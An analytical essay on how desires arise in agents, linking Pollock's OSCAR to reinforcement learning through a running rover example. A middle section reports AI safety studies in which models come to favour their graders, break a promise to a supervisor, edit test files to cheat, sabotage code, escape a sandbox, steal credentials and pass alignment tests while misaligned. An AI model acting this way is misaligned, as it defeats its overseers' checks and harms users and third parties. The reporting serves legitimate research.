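In reinforcement learning, designers build in a reward function, which assigns a number to each state the agent can be in. This is closer to a conative disposition than to an optative one, because it rates states and doesn't set goals. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward function is best to build in. They distinguished the reward that drives the agent's learning from the agent's fitness, which is how well its life serves the purpose of the designers or of natural selection.

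Their definition works as follows. An agent is born into an environment E, drawn at random from the range of environments it might face. It learns there under a reward function r, and its whole life produces a history h. A fitness function F gives that history a score. The optimal reward function r* is the one with the highest expected score:

r* = the r that maximises EXP(F(h))

The expectation averages over the environments and over the accidents of each life. Nothing in the definition requires r* to resemble F.

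In an experiment, Singh and colleagues put simulated animals in a grid of 36 squares, which walls divided into four rooms. Food was always in one corner and water in another, but the corners varied from one environment to the next. Eating relieved hunger for a single time step. Drinking relieved thirst for longer, with a one-in-ten chance at each step that thirst would return. A thirsty animal couldn't eat. Fitness was the number of steps during a life of 75,000 steps on which the animal wasn't hungry, so water added nothing to fitness directly. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. This was the best one:

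| State of the animal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

The obvious choice would be to reward the animal for not being hungry and give it 0 otherwise, since that is what fitness measures. Reward functions of this sort did very poorly. Under the best function, a hungry animal did worse by 0.04 if it was also thirsty, and every function that beat the best fitness-based one included some such penalty for thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal. When relief from thirst was too rewarding, the animals kept their thirst down far more of the time but achieved less fitness. (The odd-looking preference for thirst in the last two rows matters little, because the animals were so rarely free of hunger.)

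The designers, then, did best by building in a dislike of thirst, although they cared only about hunger. Given unlimited time, an animal rewarded only for eating should in theory have learned to drink as a means to food. But its life was finite, and the penalty for thirst led it to drink long before it could have learned that drinking helped it get food. Pollock gives the same reason for default goals, and here the benefit was measured.

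Singh and colleagues also propose that the designer's reward function should capture what holds in every environment, such as the fact that thirst prevents eating, while the agent should learn what holds only in its own, such as which corner has the water. This fits Pollock's limit well, but the experiment didn't test the limit, because the researchers let rewards depend only on hunger and thirst.

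Singh and colleagues treat curiosity as built in, though it is missing from Pollock's list of bodily states. They consider the rewards for exploration and play innate because animals explore and play even when these activities have never brought them food or anything else they need. Curiosity needs no concept of any particular thing in the world. Whether something is new depends on what the agent has already encountered, so a designer could define novelty from the agent's own records.

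Testing thousands of reward functions one at a time is slow, according to the survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Later researchers have evolved the functions instead. The survey reports that some used symbolic regression, a search through mathematical formulas, to find short, readable reward functions for Atari games and for simulated bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) describes complex behaviour emerging from evolved rewards.

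*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes rewarding each agent for every related genotype still alive, in proportion to how closely that genotype matches its own. The agent needs no concept of a relative, because the simulator compares the genotypes and gives out the reward. A programmer who controls the whole world can reward anything the program tracks, and could reward a simulated citizen for living in a democracy in the same way. The engineers of a real rover can reward it only for what its sensors or learned concepts can detect. Simulations of this kind are therefore weak evidence against Pollock's limit, even though caring about relatives seems like a motive that requires a learned concept.

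### Drives and setpoints

Bodily needs are the part of the built-in equipment that researchers have worked out in most detail. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the fact that animals keep quantities such as temperature and blood glucose close to ideal values, called setpoints. They define an animal's drive as its distance from the setpoints. If hᵢ is the present level of the i-th quantity and hᵢ* is its setpoint, then

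drive = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where n and m are numbers that shape the curve. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive.

If n = 4, m = 2 and only the rover's charge is off its setpoint, the drive is the square of the shortfall. A rover that is 6 units short has a drive of 36. Gaining 2 units lowers the drive to 16, which gives a reward of 20. If the rover had been 3 units short, the same gain would have given a reward of only 9 − 1 = 8. Charging is therefore more rewarding when the battery is nearly flat, as food is to a hungry animal. Other needs reduce the reward for charging. If the first rover's motors are also 6 units too cold, the same gain lowers its drive from about 50.9 to 39.4, and the reward is only 11.5. Keramati and Gutkin get these effects whenever n > m > 1.

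They also prove that an agent which maximises these rewards keeps its body as close to the setpoints as it can, provided that it discounts future rewards. To see why it must discount, suppose a rover starts with a drive of 4. It can cut the drive straight to 0, for a reward of 4, or let it rise to 8 and then bring it down to 0, for rewards of −4 and 8. Both routes add up to 4, so without discounting the rover has no reason to avoid the dangerous detour. If each step's delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the direct route is still worth 4, but the detour is worth only −4 + 0.9 × 8 = 3.2.

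Pollock avoids this problem, even though he sees no reason to discount the future, because he counts how much the agent likes its situation for as long as the situation lasts, whereas Keramati and Gutkin reward an agent for changes in its condition. If the rover likes its situation less when its drive is high, the detour counts against it at every moment, even without discounting. Pollock's designers would instead have to choose the zero point carefully. If they simply set liking to minus the drive, it could never rise above 0, and a rover that added up its liking over its whole life would do best to shut down early.

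An animal can't wait for food to reach its blood before registering a reward. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that it estimates the benefit from how the food tastes and feels in the mouth, and they use this to explain why people overeat very palatable food. Taste is a proxy for nourishment, as the shadow is for the hawk, and a food manufacturer can exploit this by making food that tastes more nourishing than it is.

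*Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) extends the theory to artificial agents and notes that researchers have used it to model risk aversion and cocaine addiction as well as feeding. The theory explains less about where the setpoints come from. *Where does value come from?*, by Juechems and Summerfield, treats the origin of an animal's reward function as an open challenge and reviews theories in which animals track their current and desired internal states. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) objects that homeostatic theories leave the setpoints for evolution to explain. This is a gap in a theory of animals, but it hardly matters for a rover, since the engineers can look up the battery's safe range and program it in.

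### Concepts first, preferences second

Large language models reverse the order that Pollock had in mind. Developers first train a model to predict text, and in the process it acquires something that works very much like a concept of democracy. It can explain the idea, apply it to unfamiliar cases and tell a real election from a sham. Developers then train the model's preferences, by rewarding some answers over others or by training it on written principles, so a preference about democracy can build on what the model has already learned.

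Pollock's objections to a ready-made model of the world are much weaker here. Nobody has to write the model by hand, as the builders of Cyc tried to do, and it isn't tied to one narrow environment because it is learned from an enormous range of text. Turner's difficulty doesn't apply either. Genes have to act before the brain has learned anything, but developers can wait until the network has learned its concepts. They don't have to locate the concept of democracy in the network, because training adjusts whichever connections affect the answers.

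This is consistent with Pollock's claim that a disposition can't involve a complex concept before the agent has that concept. But it counts against his view that an abstract concept like democracy could acquire value only through a long chain of conditioning that began with bodily states such as hunger and pain. A language model has no hunger, and its developers can reward its answers about democracy directly. Pollock was thinking mainly of human beings, though he found it hard to see what alternative a sophisticated artificial agent could have.

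The resulting preference is hard to classify. To a new user it seems built in, because it is there from the first conversation, but the model acquired it through reward after a great deal of learning, so it belongs with the conditioned dispositions. It is also unclear whether the developers have instilled the desire they intended. Rewarding a model for what it says about democracy may give it the goal of supporting democracy, or only a tendency to speak well of democracy when asked.

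## How does conditioning create new desires?

Psychologists distinguish two main kinds of conditioning. In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another, whatever the animal does. Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a sound that had regularly preceded food. In instrumental, or operant, conditioning, the animal's own action brings about the outcome, which makes the animal repeat the action more or less often. For example, a rat learns to press a lever that delivers food.

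The rover's attachment to the blue-lit charger may involve both kinds of conditioning. The light predicts a fast charge, so seeing it may come to raise the rover's situation-liking before any current flows. Driving towards the light has also led to fast charges, so the rover does it more often. But neither change is yet a desire for that charger. The rise in situation-liking at the sight of the light is a conditioned conative disposition, and a bare tendency to drive towards it is a habit. An optative disposition would give the rover a goal, such as being docked at that charger, and the rover could then plan a new route if a rockfall blocked the old one.

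Psychologists can often tell whether an animal is acting on a goal or a habit by making the outcome worthless to it. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and the food later makes it ill. The rat will press less if it was pressing to get the food, but will keep pressing if it was doing so out of habit.

### Pollock's case for conditioning

Pollock argues that only conditioning, "broadly construed", can attach value to a belief whose concepts an agent has had to learn. The agent's earliest likings respond to bodily states, and later ones respond to its beliefs. It can't infer the later likings from the bodily ones, because inference works on concepts and the bodily likings have none. Pollock also thinks it can't derive values from facts about the world alone. He acknowledges that conditioning fell out of favour in cognitive psychology because earlier psychologists had tried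 to explain all of cognition with it, but he still thinks it is essential at this point in an agent's development.

As Hitchcock reports, even the simplest agent that learns new reflexes by operant conditioning must have built-in likes and dislikes.

Pollock's argument concerns likings, and it doesn't show that conditioning is the only source of new desires. An agent that dislikes hunger and believes that democracies rarely have famines can reason that democracy has a high expected likability and adopt it as a goal without conditioning. But it would want democracy only as a means, so news of a fair election in a distant country wouldn't change its situation-liking. Pollock needs conditioning to explain why such news pleases people in itself.

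### The blue light, one visit at a time

The best-known mathematical rule for Pavlovian conditioning comes from the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, who published it in 1972. In a simple form, it gives the change in the strength of a cue after each trial:

ΔV = α(λ − V)

V is the current strength of the link between the cue and the outcome, λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, and α is the learning rate. The difference λ − V measures how surprising the outcome is. Learning is fast when the animal didn't expect the outcome and stops when the animal fully expects it.

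If the rover has a learning rate of 0.3, a fast charge has a λ of 1, and the blue light's strength starts at 0, each visit closes 30 per cent of the remaining gap between that strength and 1. The first fast charge raises the strength to 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.30. The second adds 0.3 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.21, bringing it to 0.51, and the third brings it to 0.657.

Then the charger breaks, so λ is 0. Over the next three visits the strength falls to 0.46, 0.32 and 0.23. This is extinction, and it takes repeated disappointment. A rover that could reason might give up the charger after reading one maintenance notice. (Extinguished responses often return in animals, which the simple rule doesn't predict.)

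When several cues are present, Rescorla and Wagner compare the outcome with the cues' combined strength. Suppose the rover has already learned that a thick cable means a fast charge, so the cable has a strength of 1. Engineers then fit a blue light to the same charger. Because the cable already predicts the charge completely, the light gains no strength however often the two appear together, an effect psychologists call blocking.

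If the cable and the light are both new, they share the credit equally. Each has a strength of 0.30 after one visit and 0.42 after two, and each approaches 0.5, even though the light does nothing for the rover's battery. The rover would correct this mistake if it tried a charger with only the thick cable or only the light, but it will seldom do so if it drives past all chargers that lack either one. A conditioned desire can therefore keep an agent away from the evidence that would correct it.

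### Passing value back along a chain

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats each visit as a single event. Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, extends it to sequences. The agent keeps an estimate of the reward that will follow each state. When it moves to the next state, it calculates an error:

error = reward + γ × V(next state) − V(present state)

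It then adds α times this error to the value of the state it has just left. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, but setting it to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple. Suppose the rover passes the crater rim, sees the blue light, docks and receives a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.3 and all values starting at 0, the values after each trip are:

| Trip | Crater rim | Blue light in view | Docked |
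|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.216 | 0.657 |
| 4 | 0.084 | 0.348 | 0.760 |

The last column repeats the Rescorla-Wagner figures. On the second trip the light gains value because it leads to docking, which already has some value. This happens even though no reward arrives when the rover sees the light. On the third trip the crater rim gains value from the light. Neuroscientists have found a similar pattern in monkeys. Their dopamine neurons at first respond to an unexpected drop of juice and, after training, to the signal that predicts it.

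A chain of conditioning could in this way reach from bodily states to something as remote as an election, but a long chain works very slowly. With the same settings, the earliest of ten events gains nothing until the tenth trip, and then only about 0.000006. The events must also recur in roughly the same order, which political events seldom do.

An agent can learn faster by replaying remembered sequences or imagining new ones, and parents can shorten the chain by praising a child directly. All of this may count as conditioning "broadly construed", in Pollock's phrase. But an agent that imagines a sequence uses its beliefs about what leads to what, so its learning starts to resemble reasoning, which conditioning was not supposed to require.

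### Reinforcement learning in Pollock's terms

Reinforcement learning applies these ideas to artificial systems. In Pollock's terms, reward resembles situation-liking, learned value resembles feature-liking, and the learned policy, which determines what the system does in each situation, resembles a set of optative dispositions.

The comparison is closest for learned value. A value function estimates the total reward that will follow a state, and Pollock defines the value of a feature as the situation-liking that it can be expected to cause over time. Both save the agent from working out the consequences each time. But a state gains learned value by preceding reward, whether or not it causes the reward. If a blue light always shines above the best charger, seeing the light has a high learned value. On Pollock's definition the light has no value, because installing it above a broken charger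 wouldn't charge the battery.

Some methods for training language models have no value function. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a model answers each question several times, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The model can acquire new dispositions in this way without storing anything that corresponds to a feature-liking.

Reward is like situation-liking in that the agent doesn't arrive at either by reasoning. But Pollock's agent can introspect its situation-liking and use it to decide what to do, whereas a training algorithm uses reward to adjust a system that may have no access to that reward. A language model usually receives no reward after training, yet its dispositions remain. Conditioning can also give situation-liking new triggers, while a reward function normally stays as its designers wrote it. Pollock discounts any liking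 that rests on a false belief, but a grader that mistakes a faked result for a real one still gives full reward.

A policy produces actions, whereas optative dispositions usually produce goals, so the closest match to a policy in Pollock's model is the disposition that prompts an action directly, without planning. Whether a trained policy also contains goals depends on how it behaves when circumstances change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, recall a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. It learned to run to the right, which was enough to reach the coin during training, so anyone who saw only the training levels would have concluded that it wanted the coin.

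### Does the agent want reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that an agent trained by reward doesn't necessarily come to want reward. On his account, reward determines how strongly training reinforces whatever produced the agent's behaviour. If the rover reached a charger because it was heading for the blue light, training strengthens its tendency to head for the blue light. The rover doesn't need the concept of reward for this to happen. Højmark and colleagues cite Turner for the point that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward or reasoning about where it comes from.

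Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, is an account of values based on this idea. It holds that an agent's values consist of many "shards". Each shard is an influence on decisions that past reinforcement has strengthened, and it becomes active in situations like those in which it formed. The rover might have one shard that steers it towards the blue light when its battery is low, and another that steers it towards unmapped ground when the battery is full. In Pollock's terms, many shards would be conditioned optative dispositions.

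The theory implies that a rover able to tamper with its own reward counter would decide whether to do so based on the desires it already has. If it wants to charge its battery and map the crater, a higher number on the counter gives it no reason to tamper.

But Turner's argument is weaker for an agent that knows about its own training. Language models are trained on a lot of text about reinforcement learning. If a model happens to reason about what its grader is checking, and this earns reward, training will strengthen that reasoning. The mechanism Turner describes can then produce a desire for reward. His claim still holds if it means only that reward doesn't automatically become what the agent wants, which is the more defensible reading.

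A model might also desire reward instrumentally, as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues mention that a model might pursue its grader's approval to prevent training from changing its other goals.

Many things happen inside an agent before it earns a reward, and another weakness of shard theory is that it doesn't by itself predict which of them training will strengthen, or by how much.

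### What training strengthens

Evolutionary biology offers a way to calculate part of the answer. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation, which describes how a trait's average level changes under natural selection, also holds for a model in training:

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω × Δs)

Here s measures how much of the trait an output shows, and ω is the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when training favours outputs that show the trait. The second term covers changes in a given output's trait score. It is zero for any trait that can be judged from the output alone, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

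For example, suppose the rover makes half its trips to blue-lit chargers and gets a fast charge on 80 per cent of those trips and 40 per cent of the others, or 60 per cent overall. If a training step multiplies the probability of each fast-charging trip by 1.2, it must multiply the probability of each slow one by 0.7 to keep the total at 1. The new share of blue-lit trips is 0.5 × (0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.55. The preference for blue has grown by 5 percentage points, although the reward depends only on charging speed.

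Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. In all but a control run, each question came with a hint such as "Another person suggested D". The hint was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Every run had 100 training steps, with 16 new questions at each step and eight answers to each question.

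The researchers then gave the models 512 questions with wrong hints. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time came to follow almost all of these wrong hints. The Price equation closely tracked this change during training.

Soubki and colleagues call this behaviour sycophancy, and they call traits that spread without being targets of the reward hitchhikers. Both descriptions may be too strong here. With four options, a hint that is right half the time is twice as accurate as guessing, so a model that was poor at arithmetic earned more reward by following it. The model may have learned to use hints as evidence, without any desire to please the person who gave them. It still made the same kind of mistake as the rover, because it kept relying on a cue where that cue was no longer useful.

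Reinforcement acts only on behaviour that occurs, so the result of training also depends on what the system does beforehand. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts the spread of a behaviour from its starting frequency and its advantage in reward. If π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour and g is its advantage, the log-odds of the behaviour grow at a rate proportional to g × π(1 − π). For a given advantage, growth is fastest when the behaviour appears in half of all attempts, and about 25 times slower when it appears in 1 per cent.

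An agent may never learn to prefer an option it rarely tries, even when that option is better. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes models that choose between a familiar key, which usually works, and a hammer, which is sometimes the better choice. When 1 in 23 decisions in the models' original training data showed the switch to the hammer, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch, and reinforcement learning closed 83 per cent of the gap to the best policy. When the switch was rarer, reinforcement learning strengthened the old preference for the key, and the models performed worse than before. The rover's preference for blue could strengthen in the same way because it rarely tries another charger.

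### When the grader becomes the goal

These results suggest when training might produce a desire for reward. Suppose a developer divides 1,000 training tasks equally among 100 environments. A habit that works in only one environment can be reinforced on at most 10 tasks, while a strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing it could be reinforced on all 1,000.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to explore the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, if training is diverse enough, reward-seeking thoughts can dominate by the end even when they are very rare at the start.

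This is difficult to test in a real model because a model that wants what its developers want will behave like one that wants its grader's approval, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two desires by changing what models believed about the grader, much as a psychologist changes the value of a rat's food.

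They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, and users who preferred loops. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared how often they used comprehensions:

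grader gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when the users prefer them

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Other versions of the test replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law.

The researchers needed two parties with opposite preferences because documents about only one party had given misleading results. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and began to use comprehensions.

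The documents described only what each party preferred and never how AI models behave, so a model couldn't just copy behaviour it had read about. This precaution was sensible because Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, found that documents discussing a model's tendency to cheat for reward could raise or lower how often it cheated, even without examples of cheating. Their finding also counts against extending Pollock's claim about conditioning to language models, since the models' dispositions changed without any reward.

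Højmark and colleagues checked their measure by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers suspect that its training was too weak to overcome the original model's preference for the grader.

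They then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during training. The balance between users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little, so the models weren't just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

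A further experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and it could complete its task only by breaking the promise. These were the rates of promise-breaking:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task. It seems to have already been acting on something like that belief.

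This is good evidence that training can make a model care about its grader's preferences, which counts against any strong version of Turner's claim. But the evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. The test also doesn't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake (a primitive desire, in Pollock's terms) or as a means to something else (an instrumental one).

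### How far a conditioned disposition spreads

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading, such as editing the tests that a program is supposed to pass. A model can do this without desiring reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that it might learn only to mark difficult tests to be skipped.

The study examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by changing the test files. The average grader gap on list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the models' methods of cheating, so both models seem to have learned something broader than those methods, though to very different degrees.

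In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat and then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its production models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage code and cooperate with malicious users, although the training hadn't rewarded either behavior.

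When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Højmark and colleagues say this technique, called inoculation prompting, works by reducing the gap between what developers intend and what they reward. They warn that it is only a partial remedy and can still lead to undesirable behaviour elsewhere.

The model cheated and received reward for it in both versions of this training, but it developed different dispositions. The simple learning rules can explain this only if the cues include the model's understanding of the situation. A model that cheats against its instructions may be learning to disregard what people want, but if it has permission to cheat, it may be learning to do as it is told. Conditioning in a language model can therefore link reward to an act under a particular description, which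 isn't possible for an animal that lacks the concepts in that description.

A later Anthropic experiment found a disposition with narrower limits. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large Claude model in 80 environments they knew could be cheated. In simulated tests of hacking skill, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' computers to obtain an answer key. The version it was trained from never made such attacks. But when no grader was in view and misbehaviour offered no reward, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the task at hand.

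Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts Hacker-Opus with a 2025 experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues, in which a model trained to write insecure code became malicious in general and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Hacker-Opus refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but would help if the prompt said that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. The grader worked as a trigger, much like the blue light. This is close to what shard theory would predict, except that the shard's object was reward. Nobody has yet established why the effects of training spread so much further in the insecure-code model than in Hacker-Opus.

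Desirable traits can also spread beyond the tasks used to train them. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes rewarding a model for traits such as honesty in realistic conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, these conversations made up a small share of the training, but the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on tests of deception and reward hacking.

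The model had evidently learned more than the answers it was rewarded for. Similarly, a model rewarded for what it says about democracy might acquire a disposition that extends well beyond those conversations. But a model that wanted only the graders' approval could also score well on benchmarks. Hacker-Opus passed many ordinary alignment tests, and its designers report that this made its misalignment very hard to detect.

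## How would a fully rational agent remove or create a desire?

In *Cognitive Carpentry*, Pollock gives two rules for revising desires. As Hitchcock reports them, a fully rational agent that judges a desired goal unsuitable stops desiring it, and one that judges a goal suitable comes to desire it. The rules apply however the desire arose. A rover that wants the blue-lit charger because of a run of lucky charges should give up that desire on the same grounds as it would a desire it had reached by reasoning.

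Hitchcock uses "extinguish" for ending a desire in this way, but he doesn't mean the gradual extinction of a conditioned response. Following a single desire through OSCAR shows the difference most clearly.

### The rover reads a maintenance notice

OSCAR keeps its reasoning in an inference graph, where each node holds a premise or a conclusion. Some links show which nodes OSCAR inferred from others, and other links show which nodes defeat an inference. In OSCAR's code, as Pollock describes it, the premise of a reason can be an earlier conclusion, a percept or a desire, so a desire can enter the graph as an input.

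Suppose that the rover's battery is low and it sees the blue light, which triggers its conditioned desire. Its graph then contains three nodes:

1. The rover wants to be docked at the blue-lit charger. (Input)
2. Being docked there is a suitable goal. (Inferred defeasibly from 1)
3. The rover should adopt the plan of driving round the crater and docking there. (Inferred from 2, together with beliefs about the route)

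Nothing defeats these inferences, so the rover sets off. On the way it receives a maintenance notice by radio, which adds three more nodes:

4. The notice reports that the blue-lit charger is faulty. (Input)
5. The charger is faulty. (Inferred defeasibly from 4)
6. Docking there has a lower expected likability than staying put. (Inferred from 5 and the rover's stored values)

Node 6 is a defeater for the inference from 1 to 2.

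In *OSCAR*, Pollock gives four rules for working out what an agent should believe in simple cases like this one. A conclusion is undefeated if it is an input or if at least one undefeated argument supports it. An argument is undefeated if every inference in it is undefeated. An argument is defeated if an undefeated argument supports a defeater for one of its inferences. If no undefeated argument does so, it is undefeated. The rover starts from nodes 1 and 4, which are inputs and therefore undefeated. Nodes 5 and 6 are also undefeated, because nothing attacks the inferences to them. Node 6 therefore defeats the inference to node 2. Node 3 depends on node 2, so it is defeated too, and the rover withdraws its plan.

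Node 1 is still there because it is an input, and the rules count every input as undefeated. Perception works the same way. If you learn that a red lamp is shining on a ball, you stop inferring that the ball is red, but it still looks red. The graph therefore explains how reasoning can stop the rover from pursuing what it wants, but not how the rover would stop wanting it. This fits *The Theoretical Basis*, which says that the belief that a goal has too low an expected likability "should override the desire". To follow Pollock's first rule, OSCAR would need a further mechanism that turned off the desire at node 1 once node 2 was defeated.

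A designer also has to make sure that the belief defeats the desire. Node 6 is a reason to think the goal unsuitable, and the desire is a reason to think it suitable. OSCAR accepts the conclusion with the stronger reason, or neither conclusion if the reasons are equally strong. If a strong desire counted as a strong reason, the rover might pursue a bad goal just because it wanted it badly. The designer could prevent this by letting the belief defeat the desire but never the reverse. Pollock says he is not confident that OSCAR handles the strengths of reasons correctly.

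After withdrawing a plan, the agent needn't start planning from scratch. Pollock recommends that it record where its planning used each belief, so that it can repair a plan when it gives up that belief. OSCAR's plans also record which later step or goal each step serves. If an ordinary charger stands beside the blue-lit one, the rover can keep the drive round the crater and change only the last step.

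An agent may also withdraw a plan when nothing is wrong with the desire behind it. Pollock describes someone who plans to visit a friend in the afternoon and then needs to run an important errand. A visit after the errand would be too rushed to enjoy, so the person should adopt the errand and drop the visit in one decision. Pollock's first rule doesn't apply here because it covers only unsuitable goals, and seeing the friend is still a suitable goal that the person can pursue tomorrow.

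### One notice or several wasted trips

The rover gave up its goal after reading one notice, whereas conditioning alone would have taken several wasted trips.

Changes made by reasoning are also quicker to reverse. Suppose the rover learns that the notice was meant for another base. This defeats the inference from node 4 to node 5, so node 6 loses its support, and nodes 2 and 3 are undefeated again. The rover can return to its old plan at once, whereas a conditioned response that had faded would need more successful visits to recover.

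But the rover's reasoning hasn't changed the conditioned link. Because the rover promptly overrides its desire and stays away from the broken charger, it has no disappointing visits to weaken the link, and the next blue light will trigger the same desire. A rover that couldn't reason would waste trips to the charger but lose most of its attachment to the light. The reasoning rover might weaken the link somewhat by imagining failed visits, if its conditioning mechanism can learn from imagined events.

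### Overriding, ending and unlearning

Reasoning could therefore change the rover in three different ways:

| What the rover does | Does it want the blue-lit charger now? | Will it want one at the next blue light? |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides the desire | Yes, but it goes elsewhere | Yes |
| Ends the desire | No | Yes |
| Changes the disposition | No | No |

Pollock's requirements vary between passages. *The Theoretical Basis* requires only overriding. In *Evaluative Cognition*, Pollock writes that a rational agent should not pursue a desire once it realises that satisfying the desire won't improve its situation-liking, and overriding is enough for that too. But in the same paper, the disappointed traveller's desire "quickly evaporates", and he thinks she would be irrational if it didn't. The two rules in *Cognitive Carpentry* also require the desire to end. He does not require the agent to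 change the disposition in any of these works.

The traveller seems to lose more than a single desire. If her wish to travel vanished on the flight home but came back with every holiday brochure, we would hardly think she had learned from the trip. But she had a miserable trip as well as a reason to change her mind, so conditioning alone could have weakened her disposition. A better test of reasoning would be a woman who has never left home and gives up the desire after reading a convincing account of what travel would be like for her. Pollock's rule implies that her desire should end just as completely as the traveller's.

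Whether it would be good to lose the disposition depends on why the goal is unsuitable. A patient who must not eat before an operation has a good reason to ignore her hunger this evening. But she would be much worse off if this reasoning removed her tendency to want food when hungry, because she will need that tendency tomorrow. One disposition produces many desires over an agent's life, so a single unsuitable goal is weak evidence against the disposition.

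If the rover discovers that blue-lit chargers are no faster than others, it has a much stronger reason to lose its disposition to want them, because it can expect the disposition to keep sending it on needless detours. If it can't lose the disposition, its new belief about the chargers stays in the graph and can defeat each new desire as soon as it arises.

### From a judgement to a new desire

Pollock's second rule covers goals that the agent doesn't yet desire. Suppose the rover's instruments show that the dust season is six weeks away, and the rover knows that a map of the crater would help its later work. OSCAR reasons forwards from what it perceives and backwards from the questions it wants to answer, and one of its permanent questions is which goals are suitable. When the two lines of reasoning meet, the rover concludes that mapping the crater before the dust season is a suitable goal.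 By the second rule, it should now desire to do so, although no disposition prompted it to.

Pollock says that a goal must have a high expected value and that the agent must also believe it will not, or may not, come about unless the agent intervenes. A solar-powered rover may like sunrise very much, but it has no reason to make sunrise a goal, because it expects the sun to rise anyway. This condition also gives an agent another reason to drop a desire. If a second rover has already mapped the crater, the first can stop wanting to map it, however useful the map is.

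Hitchcock lists three moves that Pollock holds open to rational criticism even though they are not inferences from one belief to another: desiring a goal because one judges it suitable, adopting a plan because of its value, and acting on one's strongest desire. Someone can correctly believe that a goal is suitable and still not desire it. Pollock counts this as irrational and gives himself as an example. He knows that he always enjoys skiing, but this doesn't make him want to go.

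Taken literally, the second rule is too demanding for an agent with limited time. Many small improvements would count as suitable goals. The rover might judge it suitable to wipe its camera lens, straighten its antenna and photograph each nearby stone, and every resulting desire would start the planner working. OSCAR can deal with important matters first and postpone the rest, but a desire that is always postponed is no more useful to the agent than a stored belief that the goal would be worth pursuing. A more sensible rule would require a desire only when the goal is good enough to justify some planning.

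### The thirsty castaway

In Pollock's model, an agent with conflicting desires to act now should follow the strongest. This works well only if the strength of each desire matches the expected value of satisfying it. When a desire comes from an adopted plan, Pollock requires the agent to match the desire's strength to the expected likability of the remaining part of the plan. Hitchcock thinks Pollock assumes a similar match for desires that come from optative dispositions, and finds that assumption implausible.

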